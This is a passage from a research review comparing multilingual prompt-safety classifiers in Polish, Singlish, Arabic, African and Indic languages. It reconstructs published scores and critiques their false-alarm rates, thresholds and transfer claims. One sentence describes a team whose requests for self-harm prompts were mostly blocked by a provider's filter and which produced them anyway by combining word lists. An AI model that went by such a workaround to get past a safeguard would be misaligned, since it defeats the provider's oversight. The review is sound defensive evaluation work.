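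A judge that labels prompts would not face that pattern, so these rates do not carry over directly to tests of prompt classifiers. The rates also include human mistakes. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same item again. Still, Vij and colleagues conclude that a model judge is a useful baseline that needs human oversight, and the size of the disagreement affects any test labelled this way. If a judge mislabels 15% of the prompts, a perfect classifier scores only 85% accuracy, and a worse classifier that shares the judge's mistakes can score higher.

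### Rare harm and small safe sets

Precision falls when harmful prompts are rare, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. A classifier with 85% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 94% on a test set where half the prompts are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, it flags 85 harmful prompts and 495 safe ones, so its precision is 85 / 580, or about 15%.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the classifier's flags to be right at that share of harmful prompts. A test with 250 safe prompts can hardly measure a rate that low, since 0.9% of 250 is about two prompts. Even a classifier that flagged none of the 250 could have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.2% by the usual 95% bound, and at that rate only 42% of its flags would be right.

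### A false-alarm rate of zero

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested their guard model for Indian languages on XSTest, an English set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts. They report an over-refusal rate (the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged) of 0.00%.

They also report that the model refused 58.44% of all 450 prompts. By that figure, it must have refused some safe ones, because only 200 prompts (44.4%) were unsafe.

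A refusal rate of 58.44% over 450 prompts means 263 refusals. If all 263 refused prompts counted as unsafe, the model's reported rejection rate of 58.57% for unsafe prompts fits only a total of 449 unsafe prompts, since 263 is 58.71% of 448 and 58.44% of 450. That would leave one prompt that counted as safe.

| Published figure | Value | Counts that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, all prompts | 58.44% | 263 / 450 |
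| Unsafe prompts rejected | 58.57% | 263 / 449 |
| Overall accuracy | 58.67% | 264 / 450 |
| Unsafe prompts accepted | 41.33% | 186 / 450 |
| Safe prompts refused | 0.00% | 0 / 1 |

This is a reconstruction from rounded percentages, but it fits every published figure. The most likely cause is an evaluation script that misread XSTest's labels and treated nearly every prompt as unsafe, in which case the 0% would be based on one prompt.

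By XSTest's real labels, only 200 of its prompts are unsafe, so at least 63 of the 263 refusals were of safe prompts. The model's true false-alarm rate on XSTest was therefore at least 25% and may have been much higher.

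## How much does fine-tuning improve detection in the target language?

Two teams fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 3 on a target language. Its F1 rose by 5 points after training on a few thousand Polish examples and by about 35 points after training on Singlish. Fine-tuned classifiers have a much smaller advantage over the best existing multilingual classifier, about one point in Polish and none in Arabic.

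### Polish: PL-Guard

Polish is the best-documented case. *PL-Guard* started from about 7,400 texts, mostly chatbot answers and the rest user questions. Language models wrote nearly all of them. Llama Guard proposed a label for each text, and human annotators checked and corrected the labels. Three annotators agreed closely on the first 100 texts, so one person checked each of the rest.

The team kept 900 texts for testing, 50 for each of Llama Guard's 14 harm categories and 200 safe ones, and trained on the other 6,487. A larger training set of about 150,000 adds machine-translated examples from the WildGuard and PolyGuard datasets. Each score in the table is the average of the F1 for safe texts and the F1 for unsafe texts, so a classifier that called every text unsafe would get 44 on the 900 texts. The second test adds 1 to 20 random errors, such as typos and missing accents, to each of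 them. The third is WildGuard's test set translated into Polish.

| Classifier and Polish training data | PL-Guard test | Same test with errors | WildGuard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, none | 84.0 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, 6,487 checked texts | 88.9 | 78.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, all 150,000 | 93.8 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| HerBERT, 6,487 checked texts | 92.7 | 91.3 | 67.8 |
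| HerBERT, all 150,000 | 93.5 | 87.9 | 82.8 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version), as released | 92.4 | 88.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini, given category definitions | 85.9 | 80.3 | not tested |

Llama Guard gained 4.9 points from the checked texts and another 4.9 from the translated ones. The comparison is fair because the model, the test and the harm categories stay the same. If anything, the test is biased towards the original model, because that model drafted the labels.

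The small HerBERT encoder did about as well as the retrained guard model and was far more robust to typing errors. But it beat PolyGuard, which already covers Polish, by only about one point, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 safe texts in the test. The team concludes that multilingual models consistently did worse than small classifiers tuned on Polish. HerBERT is one such classifier, but PolyGuard beat both of the team's larger models when they were trained only on the checked Polish texts.

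HerBERT's high score also depends on the test. After training on the checked texts alone, it scored 92.7 on texts from the same collection but 67.8 on the WildGuard test, ten points below a Llama Guard model with no Polish training. Adding the translated data raised the WildGuard score to 82.8, though much of this data comes from WildGuard's training set.

GPT-4.1, a large general model, was better than HerBERT at naming the type of harm. Given only a list of category definitions, it had an F1 of 78.3, compared with 66.3 for the best HerBERT. On the texts with errors, GPT-4.1 fell to 53.0 at best, below HerBERT's 59.9.

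### Polish: Bielik Guard on real messages

Wróbel and colleagues trained their Bielik Guard classifiers on real prompts from Polish chatbot users and some social media posts. Seven or eight volunteers rated each of the 6,885 texts. The researchers trained the classifier to predict the share of raters who saw a given harm, rather than settling disagreements by vote. If 66% of raters call a text hateful, the target is 0.66, so the classifier learns which cases are borderline.

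Bielik Guard has no score from before fine-tuning, because its encoder had no classification head until then. In one experiment, the small and large versions were trained on only a third of the texts and tested on the other 4,590. Their average F1 scores over the five harm categories were 77.0 and 78.5. Both scored lowest on hate, at 62.8 and 66.7.

The more informative test used 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish chatbot users, none from the training set. Each classifier ran at its default settings. Two annotators judged every message flagged by any classifier, applying each classifier's policy separately, and a third settled disagreements. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

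| Classifier | Messages flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, 124M parameters | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| Bielik Guard, 443M parameters | 89 | 67 | 22 | 75.3% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard, 124M parameters | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |

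The PL-Guard team's released encoder, HerBERT-PL-Guard, caught almost the same number of harmful messages as the small Bielik Guard but raised over seven times as many false alarms. At 100,000 messages a day, that would mean about 4,700 wrongly flagged messages instead of about 630.

Part of the difference comes from the classifiers' policies. Bielik Guard covers five categories of harm, while the others cover nine to fifteen and so have more reasons to flag a message. Judging each classifier by its own policy makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, because some policies are harder to apply than others.

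The test also doesn't measure recall, because nobody read the messages that every classifier passed. The annotations could still give an upper limit on a classifier's recall, calculated by dividing the number of harmful messages it caught by the number caught by at least one classifier. Wróbel and colleagues do not report this limit.

### Polish: Baszta and synthetic prompts

Górski and colleagues, at the company Billennium, tried to improve on Bielik Guard mainly by changing the data. They trained their classifier, Baszta, on 26,248 texts, none of which they labelled by hand. The texts include Bielik Guard's data, public collections of Polish hate speech and cyberbullying, and translated posts about self-harm.

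Most of these texts are statements, but people who want harmful help from a chatbot tend to give it commands, so the team added 1,294 synthetic commands, about 5% of the total. A GPT-5 model wrote many of the prompts about crime and sex. The provider's filter blocked about 90% of requests for self-harm prompts, so the team made those by combining lists of verbs, targets and actions.

Removing all the synthetic prompts lowered the average F1 on the hard set of 520 toxic Polish prompts from 63.3 to 47.2, the largest effect of the ten changes the team tested. But the team chose the style of the synthetic prompts to match this test and set the thresholds on the same 520 prompts. Only four of those prompts are vulgar, yet that category counts for a fifth of the average. The result is good evidence that matching the style of the messages helps, but weak evidence of how much.

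The reported gain in F1 for crime is mostly an artefact. F1 rose from 67.5 in the earliest version of Baszta to 98.5 in a version with 340 synthetic crime prompts, but a version without those prompts also scored 98.5. A classifier that flagged every prompt as crime would score the same, since nearly all the hard prompts concern crime. The average score given to crime prompts is a better sign of improvement, and it rose from 0.19 towards 0.55.

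Górski and colleagues also show that threshold settings can make one classifier wrongly appear better than another. Baszta had an average F1 of 69.9 on part of the hard set, compared with a published 61.9 for the small Bielik Guard, but only Baszta's thresholds had been tuned for these prompts. When the team tuned both on the same 187 prompts and tested them on the other 333, Bielik Guard led by 78.2 to 71.2, though that difference could also be due to chance.

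The team compared every test set with Baszta's training texts and found that the training texts contained 899 of the 900 PL-Guard test items. They therefore discarded Baszta's F1 of 99.7 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard as memorisation.

The study's most useful comparison tested four classifiers on the same Polish texts. Baszta and Bielik Guard used thresholds chosen on a separate balanced dataset, while the other two used their default settings.

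| Classifier | Translated PolyGuard prompts: F1 | Safe PolyGuard prompts flagged | Hard prompts caught (of 520) | Cyberbullying posts: F1 | Forum posts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baszta | 56.2 | 35.7% | 90.6% | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Bielik Guard, small | 47.5 | 19.7% | 67.5% | 43.3 | 75.4 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 81.6 | 7.0% | 99.2% | 45.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.5% | 98.5% | 26.2 | 26.3 |

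The PolyGuard prompts are the test data closest to what a prompt-safety classifier has to handle. On these prompts, Baszta and Bielik Guard did worse than flagging everything, which would score about 61. Qwen3Guard, a small multilingual model with no special Polish training, beat both. HerBERT-PL-Guard did best, but it was trained on PolyGuard's Polish training data and uses the same harm categories. Polish training clearly helped with cyberbullying and forum posts, where Qwen3Guard missed most of the harmful text.

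This ranking is almost the reverse of the one on real messages, largely because 44% of the PolyGuard prompts are harmful and few real messages are. Bielik Guard's low false-alarm rate also comes with lower recall. At the default threshold used on real messages, its F1 on the PolyGuard prompts was only 29.0.

### Human labels and synthetic text in Polish

None of the three teams trained the same model on equal amounts of human-labelled and synthetic data, and they used different harm categories. Their results suggest what each kind of data contributes, but cannot show which improves detection more.

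Training on real messages with human labels seems to keep false alarms low on real traffic. Bielik Guard, which had the most data of this kind for its size, performed far better than the other models on the 3,000 user prompts, though its narrower policy also helped.

Translated data broadened HerBERT's coverage, raising its score by 15 points on the WildGuard test and by 13 points for naming the harm category. It added less than a point on the PL-Guard test and lowered the score by 3.4 points on the version with errors, perhaps because clean translations contain few misspellings.

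A small amount of synthetic data can supply a style of request that the real data lacks. Górski and colleagues also compared plain PolyGuard prompts with ones that disguise the request as role-play or fiction. Baszta's F1 was 1.9 points lower on the disguised prompts, and Bielik Guard's was 8.7 points lower. The difference between the two drops is just small enough that chance could explain it.

Training text therefore seems to help more when it closely resembles the messages the classifier will receive, and whether a person or a model wrote it seems to matter less. PL-Guard's checked data fits this view. It consists of model-written texts with human-checked labels, and training on it works best for texts from the same source. It makes sense for an operator to label several thousand real messages first, then generate the kinds of harmful requests that those messages rarely contain.

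A good score on familiar text may also reflect little more than vocabulary. Górski and colleagues trained a simple classifier that weighs only words and short letter sequences. Its average F1 was 86.8 on text similar to the training data, compared with 91.1 for Baszta, and 46.2 on the hard prompts, compared with 49.6 for Baszta.

### Singlish: LionGuard

The Singapore government's classifier shows larger gains, but over moderation services that had not been tuned for Singapore. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2025) reported that the classifier's first version beat widely used services on Singlish text by at least 14% at separating safe from unsafe text and by up to 51% at identifying the type of harm.

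That lead was gone when Tan and colleagues later tested a slightly updated version of the first LionGuard on RabakBench, the safety test for Singapore, which follows a newer list of harms. The classifier scored 58.4 on the Singlish part, below four commercial services that scored from 62.5 to 69.6. The services may have improved in the meantime, but a classifier can also lose its advantage when the definition of harm changes.

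Of LionGuard 2's 26,207 training texts, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 are comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as chatbot requests, and the rest are English. Three language models labelled the texts. The team chose them from six candidates because they agreed best with six human labellers on a sample. The team kept only the texts on which all three models agreed, so the training data excludes those the labellers found hard. Bielik Guard instead uses disagreement as information.

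On the Singlish part of RabakBench, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1, and the best rival, Amazon's moderation service, had 69.6. Largely the same researchers built RabakBench and LionGuard 2, using the same six kinds of harm. They mapped the rivals' categories onto those six and ignored flags for anything else, such as medical advice. They also ran every system at a threshold of 0.5, and the Baszta comparison shows how much that can lower a rival's score. The shared categories and the fixed threshold probably each account for some of the 18.5-point lead.

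The team's other experiments give stronger evidence for training on local data. With the same embeddings and the same kind of head, a classifier trained only on English datasets averaged an F1 of 45.3, one trained only on Singaporean comments averaged 80.3, and one trained on both averaged 81.5. The Singaporean comments match the test data in subject and style as well as language, so language alone does not explain the 35-point gap.

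Llama Guard 3 scored 55.2 on the Singlish part of RabakBench as released and 89.8 after fine-tuning in the LoRA pilot described earlier. Some of this gain probably came from learning the Singaporean harm categories rather than Singlish.

When the team added GPT-4o-mini's Malay and Tamil translations to the Singlish training data, F1 on the Tamil part of RabakBench fell from 50.9 to 23.1. They suspect that GPT-4o-mini softened or misread toxic text while translating it.

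Native speakers also wrote 391 test messages in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, many of them deliberately tricky. LionGuard 2 labelled 85.5% of the Chinese messages and 79.5% of the Malay ones correctly, compared with 81.2% and 70.5% for Microsoft's Azure service. In Tamil, it labelled only 40.7% correctly, against 66.7% for Azure. Overall, Azure was slightly ahead, with 72.6% correct to LionGuard 2's 70.6%. Only 82 of the messages are safe, too few to measure false alarms in any one language.

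### Arabic: FanarGuard

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a classifier for Arabic and English that scores a prompt together with the chatbot's reply, so it is not strictly a prompt-safety classifier. It gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for fit with Arab cultural norms. The cultural score is meant to catch replies that most safety tests would pass, such as a statement that frog meat is fine to eat.

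The dataset has 468,000 prompt–response pairs, about 374,000 of them for training. The safety examples come from public English datasets. For the cultural examples, the team drew up a list of sensitive topics from complaints by users of an Arabic chatbot, and models wrote prompts on those topics. Google Translate produced the Arabic versions. Four language models were available as judges, and the team copied each pair's score to its translation. Three people rated a sample of over 200 translations at 4.49 out of 5 on average. One serious error turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

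The team tested safety on five English benchmarks and on Arabic translations of them. The table gives the average F1.

| Classifier | Parameters | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard, encoder version | 0.4 billion | 83 | 81 |
| FanarGuard, larger Gemma-based version | 4 billion | 83 | 82 |
| PolyGuard, Ministral version | 8 billion | 79 | 83 |
| PolyGuard, smallest version | 0.5 billion | 73 | 71 |
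| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 81 | 76 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86 | 57 |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 85 | 29 |

Classifiers trained on Arabic detect unsafe Arabic prompts much better than those with no Arabic training. WildGuard and MD-Judge, which lead in English, score 29 and 56 points lower in Arabic. FanarGuard scores about the same as PolyGuard, which was also trained on translated Arabic data, but has a twentieth of the parameters. Both FanarGuard's Arabic training data and the tests are translations, so the scores may overstate performance on prompts originally written in Arabic.

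The cultural test is closer to real use. It has 1,448 question–answer pairs, and users asked most of the questions in Arabic. Three bilingual annotators scored each answer. The 4-billion-parameter FanarGuard was off by 0.79 points on average. A single annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80, and a single judge model differed from the annotators' average by 0.91. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that FanarGuard agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

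That conclusion rests on a comparison that favours FanarGuard. Its scores were compared with the average of three annotators, while each annotator was compared with the average of two, which is noisier. A classifier can also keep its average error low by avoiding extreme scores. On a measure of how consistently two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 1 is perfect, the annotators reached 0.64, FanarGuard 0.54 and the judge models 0.38.

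FanarGuard's lead over the judges is also less clear than it looks. The researchers compared it with individual judges but trained it on labels that combine several judges, and a combined score is usually more accurate than a single one. The average error does not show how many of the 363 culturally unacceptable answers the classifier would flag.

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qatar's national AI platform now uses the 4-billion-parameter version to check both user messages and replies. Scores on message-reply pairs do not measure how well it judges a message before any reply exists.

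### African languages: AfriGuard

Azime and colleagues used part of AfriGuard for training. Each of the ten languages has between 948 and 980 training prompts, built from about 250 scenarios. The test prompts come from different scenarios, but Grok 3 generated both sets, so their style is similar.

Each split has the same number of prompts in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, which suggests that these three Nigerian languages share scenarios. In that case, a model trained on all three would be tested on unseen scenarios only if the test sets for all three contained the same ones.

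The researchers also made AfriGuard-XL, a larger synthetic set with variants of the scenarios for 40 countries. It has no human labels and no translations into African languages, so it can teach a model about local situations but not about the languages.

Azime and colleagues fine-tuned three kinds of model on this data. Guard models label prompts and are the only ones comparable with the other classifiers here. Refusal detectors judge whether a chatbot's reply declined the request, and the researchers report a 43.9% improvement over existing detectors. They also trained chatbots on safe and unsafe prompts paired with suitable replies, which "substantially" improved the chatbots' overall safety.

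Evidence that fine-tuning makes a chatbot safer does not show that it improves a classifier. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages only because their replies were too poor to be useful. Fine-tuning could turn such replies into proper refusals without making the model any better at recognising harm.

The headline result for the guard models is performance "competitive with models up to 30× larger". This shows that they take little compute to run, but not how much fine-tuning improved their detection. Models in the AfriGuard test scored from near chance to about 90, so matching a larger model could mean either weak or strong detection.

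### Which comparisons are like for like

The table uses F1 unless it says otherwise.

| Classifier and training data | Test | Before, or best rival | After | False alarms | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 6,487 checked Polish texts | PL-Guard | 84.0 (same model) | 88.9 | Not reported | Like for like |
| Llama Guard 3, 150,000 mostly translated Polish texts | PL-Guard | 84.0 (same model) | 93.8 | Not reported | Like for like |
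| HerBERT, the same 150,000 texts | PL-Guard | 92.4 (PolyGuard) | 93.5 | 4.70% of real prompts | Same test and harm categories |
| Bielik Guard, 6,285 real texts with volunteer labels | 3,000 real prompts, precision | 31.6% (HerBERT-PL-Guard) | 77.7% | 0.63% of real prompts | Different harm categories |
| Baszta, 26,248 texts including 1,294 synthetic | 520 hard prompts | 47.2 (no synthetic data) | 63.3 | 5.5% of safe text for the final version, at other thresholds | Like for like, with thresholds set on the test |
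| LionGuard, Singlish text | Singlish text | Moderation services | At least 14% better | Not reported | Rivals not tuned for Singapore |
| Llama Guard 3, about 31,000 Singlish sentences | RabakBench | 55.2 (same model) | 89.8 | Not reported | Same model, new harm categories |
| LionGuard 2, 26,207 texts with model labels | RabakBench | 69.6 (Amazon) | 88.1 | Not reported | Rivals' harm categories remapped |
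| LionGuard 2, local and English data | Average of tests | 45.3 (English data only) | 81.5 | Not reported | Like for like |
| FanarGuard, 374,000 pairs with model scores | Five translated Arabic tests | 83 (PolyGuard) | 82 | Not reported | Same tests, different policies |
| AfriGuard guard models, about 960 prompts per language | AfriGuard | Models up to 30 times larger | "Competitive" | Not reported | No common measure of the gain |

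Like-for-like gains range from 5 to 36 points, and the smaller ones come from the model that already handled the language fairly well. Llama Guard started at 84.0 in Polish and had little room to improve, while the English-only head started at 45.3 on Singaporean text.

The leads over outside models are less reliable, because a classifier has an advantage when it is scored on its own harm categories, even if it handles the language no better. This advantage partly explains Bielik Guard's lead in precision and LionGuard 2's lead on RabakBench. Where a strong multilingual classifier had already been trained on the language, as PolyGuard had for Polish and Arabic, the main benefit of fine-tuning a new one was a smaller, cheaper model.

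False alarms are the biggest gap in the evidence. Only the Polish classifiers have published false-alarm rates on ordinary messages, and these rates differed more than sevenfold between two encoders of equal size, both fine-tuned on Polish. An F1 gain in Singlish or Arabic could therefore come with a low or a high false-alarm rate.

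## Does a classifier trained on one language work in others?

A classifier trained on one language often works in others, provided that the underlying model learned those languages in pretraining. Two studies report safety classifiers' scores both before and after training, and in most of their tests about half to nine tenths of the gain in one language carried over to another. But the other language was always English, Spanish or German. Studies that cover languages with little text mostly report scores only after training, so they do not show how much the training contributed.

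### The score and the gain

A classifier fine-tuned on Polish might do well in Czech because of the Polish training or because it already handled Czech. The transferred share separates the two:

transferred share = gain in the other language / gain in the target language

In an invented example, a classifier has an F1 of 60 in both the target language and another language. After fine-tuning on the target language, it scores 85 there and 72 in the other language. The gains are 25 and 12 points, so 12 / 25 = 48% of the gain transfers. If the classifier had already scored 72 in the other language before fine-tuning and stayed there, its final score would be the same, but none of the gain would have transferred.

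The share of the gain that transfers is unreliable when the gain in the target language is small. Gains of 1.0 point in the target language and 0.7 in another give a share of 70%, although both could easily be chance. Starting scores also matter, because a low score leaves more room to improve. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), on general language tasks, compares the effect of Arabic fine-tuning on Semitic languages and on others. Average accuracy before fine-tuning was 59.9% in the Semitic languages and 82.7% in the others, which inflated the Semitic group's raw gains. After adjustment for starting accuracy, the Semitic languages gained less than the others.

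### Shares in Polish and French

The first three rows of this table use scores from *PL-Guard*, which tested its classifiers on Polish and English versions of the same test sets. The last two use scores from *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small multilingual classifier called DuoGuard. The shares are calculated from the published scores.

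| Classifier | Data added | Test | F1 in the training language | F1 in the other language | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 150,000 Polish texts | WildGuard | Polish: 78.4 to 83.6 | English: 78.9 to 83.6 | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 150,000 Polish texts | PL-Guard | Polish: 84.0 to 93.8 | English: 78.6 to 83.2 | 47% |
| HerBERT, already trained on 6,487 Polish texts | The other 143,500 Polish texts | WildGuard | Polish: 67.8 to 82.8 | English: 63.9 to 63.7 | None |
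| DuoGuard's base model, trained on English | French texts | OpenAI Moderation | French: 51.3 to 65.2 | Spanish: up 7.4 | 53% |
| DuoGuard's base model, trained on English | French texts | OpenAI Moderation | French: 51.3 to 65.2 | German: up 12.9 | 93% |

The 90% figure is probably too high for new messages. Much of the added data comes from WildGuard's training set, and familiarity with that collection can help in English as well as in Polish.

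The 47% may not measure transfer. According to the paper's text, the models were trained only on Polish, but the results table for the English version of the PL-Guard test labels the training data "PL-Guard-en". If that label is right, the classifiers were trained on English translations.

The added texts greatly raised the Polish score of HerBERT, a Polish-only encoder, but did not improve its English score. The same texts raised Llama Guard's score by 4.2 points in Polish and 4.0 in English. So labels in one language are not enough to improve a classifier in another. The model also needs vectors that already match between the two languages, which the multilingual pretraining described earlier can provide.

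For DuoGuard, Deng and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model first on English data alone, then on English and French data. Adding French improved scores in German almost as much as in French, but only about half as much in Spanish, although Spanish is much closer to French. English scores rose as well. The French data added new content as well as a new language, so some of the improvement might have come from having many more examples, whatever their language. Deng and colleagues did not train on English translations of the same French texts, which would separate the two effects. They also used only one translated test set for this comparison.

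Classifiers trained only on English leave a large performance gap in other languages. Joshi and colleagues compared CultureGuard, which was trained on translated data, with a guard model built on the same base model but trained only on English. The English-only model had an average F1 of 64.22 across their test languages, against 81.69 for CultureGuard. There is no score from before safety training for comparison, so the share of the gain that transfers from English is unknown.

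### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to rely on transfer. Its classifier covers 100 languages with safety training in only 13. It is built on XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), a multilingual encoder pretrained on 100 languages. CREST-Base has 279 million parameters and CREST-Large has 560 million.

To choose the 13 languages, Bansal and Mishra translated MultiJail's harmful prompts into all 100 languages. They used XLM-R to turn each translated prompt into a vector, then averaged the vectors for each language. Finally, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the 100 averages into eight clusters of nearby vectors.

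The clusters follow language families only roughly. Hindi and Bengali share a cluster with Tamil and Kannada, which belong to an unrelated family, and Georgian is grouped with Arabic, Persian and Turkish. The choice of eight clusters is also poorly justified. Bansal and Mishra write that they chose eight because "inertia" was highest there, but inertia measures how spread out the clusters are and is highest when there is only one.

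They took one or two relatively well-resourced languages from each cluster: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. The paper calls all 13 high-resource, but this overstates the resources available for Filipino, a standard form of Tagalog, because Tagalog has little web text.

CREST trains on only the prompts from Aegis 2.0, an English set of 30,000 human-labelled examples. Bansal and Mishra machine-translated them into the other 12 languages, combined all 13 versions, and trained the whole encoder together with a new head that classifies prompts as safe or harmful.

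CREST's cross-language experiments used six English safety sets and machine translations of them. Four of the six (HarmBench, StrongReject, RedTeam2k and JBB-Judge) contain only harmful prompts, so F1 on them depends on recall alone, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100. The other two, JBB-Behaviors and the Aegis test set, mix harmful and safe prompts. Flagging everything would score 66.7 on JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of each. If at least 42% of the Aegis prompts are harmful, flagging everything would produce a six-test average above 87.6, the best average in any of these experiments. The two mixed sets are therefore a better guide to whether the classifier can tell safe prompts from harmful ones.

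### One training language, many test languages

Bansal and Mishra trained separate classifiers on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi, and tested each on 15 languages of the Indic cluster. The Hindi classifier had an average F1 of 85.62 over the six tests, the Kannada classifier 84.84 and the Sindhi classifier 78.03.

They also compared Hindi training with direct training in two languages that have less text.

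| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Sindhi | 85.59 | 86.11 |
| Assamese | 84.65 | 83.91 |

Training on Hindi data worked as well as training on data in the target language, to within a point. This is encouraging for a developer with no labeled Sindhi or Assamese prompts, but both datasets were machine-translated from the same English prompts, and the Hindi translation is probably better. Prompts written by Sindhi speakers might have worked better than either.

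The classifier trained on Sindhi, a language with little text, scored 85.59 on Sindhi but averaged 78.03 across the cluster. It did worse in related languages than the classifier trained on Hindi, which is a bad sign for the idea that work on a small language will also help in related ones. Poor Sindhi translations in the training data could also explain this result, and the experiment includes only one language at each resource level.

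In a second experiment, Bansal and Mishra tested transfer between clusters. They trained one classifier on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, and tested each on six languages from the Indic cluster and six from the East and Southeast Asian cluster. The table adds separate averages for the two kinds of test, calculated from their results.

| Tested on | Trained on | All six tests | Four harmful-only tests | Two mixed tests |
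|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic languages | Hindi | 86.26 | 91.0 | 76.8 |
| Indic languages | Chinese | 82.68 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| Indic languages | Hindi and Chinese | 87.61 | 93.8 | 75.3 |
| East and Southeast Asian languages | Chinese | 85.83 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| East and Southeast Asian languages | Hindi | 85.07 | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| East and Southeast Asian languages | Hindi and Chinese | 87.36 | 92.5 | 77.0 |

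Training within the cluster beat training outside it by 3.6 points for the Indic languages, but by only 0.8 for the East and Southeast Asian ones. Most of the Indic advantage comes from the harmful-only tests. On the mixed tests, training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by about one point.

Bansal and Mishra's classifier trained on both languages caught more harmful prompts, but on both mixed tests it scored lower than the classifier trained on the cluster's own language. It most likely flagged more prompts overall, including safe ones. Bansal and Mishra nevertheless conclude that combining the two languages helped both clusters.

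They also write that Hindi transferred better than Chinese because Hindi training produces richer and more transferable representations, while Chinese training produces features tied to individual characters. This is a guess, since they did not examine either classifier's representations.

### The full model on languages it never trained on

Bansal and Mishra tested the 13-language classifiers on 11 languages absent from the safety training: Galician, Icelandic, Afrikaans, Slovenian, Sinhala, Thai, Marathi, Pashto, Javanese, Hausa and Georgian. XLM-R's pretraining data included all 11, and each belongs to the same cluster as at least one training language.

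CREST-Large averaged an F1 of 84.8 over the 11 languages, compared with 86.3 in English. CREST-Base averaged 81.5, compared with 83.7. These small gaps are the paper's main evidence for transfer to languages with little text.

The gap between English and the unseen languages is larger on tests that include safe prompts. On the four tests with only harmful prompts, CREST-Large averaged 88.4 in the unseen languages and 88.7 in English. On the two tests with both safe and harmful prompts, it averaged 77.5 in the unseen languages and 81.7 in English. Since it caught harmful prompts about equally often in both, the extra errors in the unseen languages were probably safe prompts flagged as harmful. In Thai, its F1 on JBB-Behaviors was 68.6, barely above the 66.7 it would get by flagging every prompt, and CREST-Base scored 62.4.

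CREST-Large performs almost as well in well-resourced languages absent from its training data as in those included. It scored 86.1 in French and Italian and 85.3 in Portuguese, compared with 85.7 in German and 85.6 in Spanish, which were in the data. The paper states that CREST-Large beat all rivals in most well-resourced languages, including French and Spanish. In the paper's results, however, the smallest PolyGuard model scored higher in French and Spanish, while CREST-Large led by a point or less in German, Italian and Portuguese.

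Bansal and Mishra also tested code-mixing, the use of several languages in one message, with a public set of harmful prompts called CSRT. CREST-Base had an F1 of 93.2 and CREST-Large 92.5, ahead of the larger PolyGuard (90.6), the smallest PolyGuard (85.4) and Llama Guard 3 (76.9). Because every CSRT prompt is harmful, these scores correspond to recall of about 87% for CREST-Base and 62% for Llama Guard 3. The test doesn't cover harmless mixed messages, which make up most of what bilingual users send.

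Two further tests use prompts about local culture rather than prompts translated from English. On one of them, IndicSafe, which covers South Asia, CREST-Base scored 80.5 and CREST-Large 81.8 in the original languages. When the prompts were translated into English, the two models scored 83.7 and 84.9, below the larger PolyGuard (91.4) and the English-only WalledGuard (88.1).

The second test, Cultural Kaleidoscope, contains only harmful questions. CREST-Base had an F1 of 69.4 and CREST-Large 56.8, which means they caught about 53% and 40% of the questions. DuoGuard had the highest F1, at 76.6. Bansal and Mishra cite CREST's weak result as an example of what training on machine translations misses. They do not explain why the larger model did worse.

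Most of CREST's evidence has the same weakness, because both the training data and nearly all the test sets are translations of English. CREST, like Bielik Guard, also has no score from before training, so its results show how well a classifier performs in Sindhi or Hausa but not what share of the gain from training transferred to those languages.

### Safe prompts that sound harmful

CREST also did poorly on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous. CREST-Base scored 67.0 and CREST-Large 69.8, while flagging all 450 prompts would score 61.5. Such prompts are a problem even in English, and Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the problem gets much worse in languages with little text.

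They trained a simple classifier on a chat model's internal vectors, much like the head on frozen embeddings described earlier. They used only English prompts for training, then applied the classifier unchanged to machine translations of the test prompts into nine other languages. In the easy condition, the safe prompts were ordinary instructions that did not resemble the harmful ones. In the hard condition, all the prompts came from XSTest. The table gives the classifier's AUC on vectors from Qwen2.5 7B.

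| Language | Easy safe prompts | Hard safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
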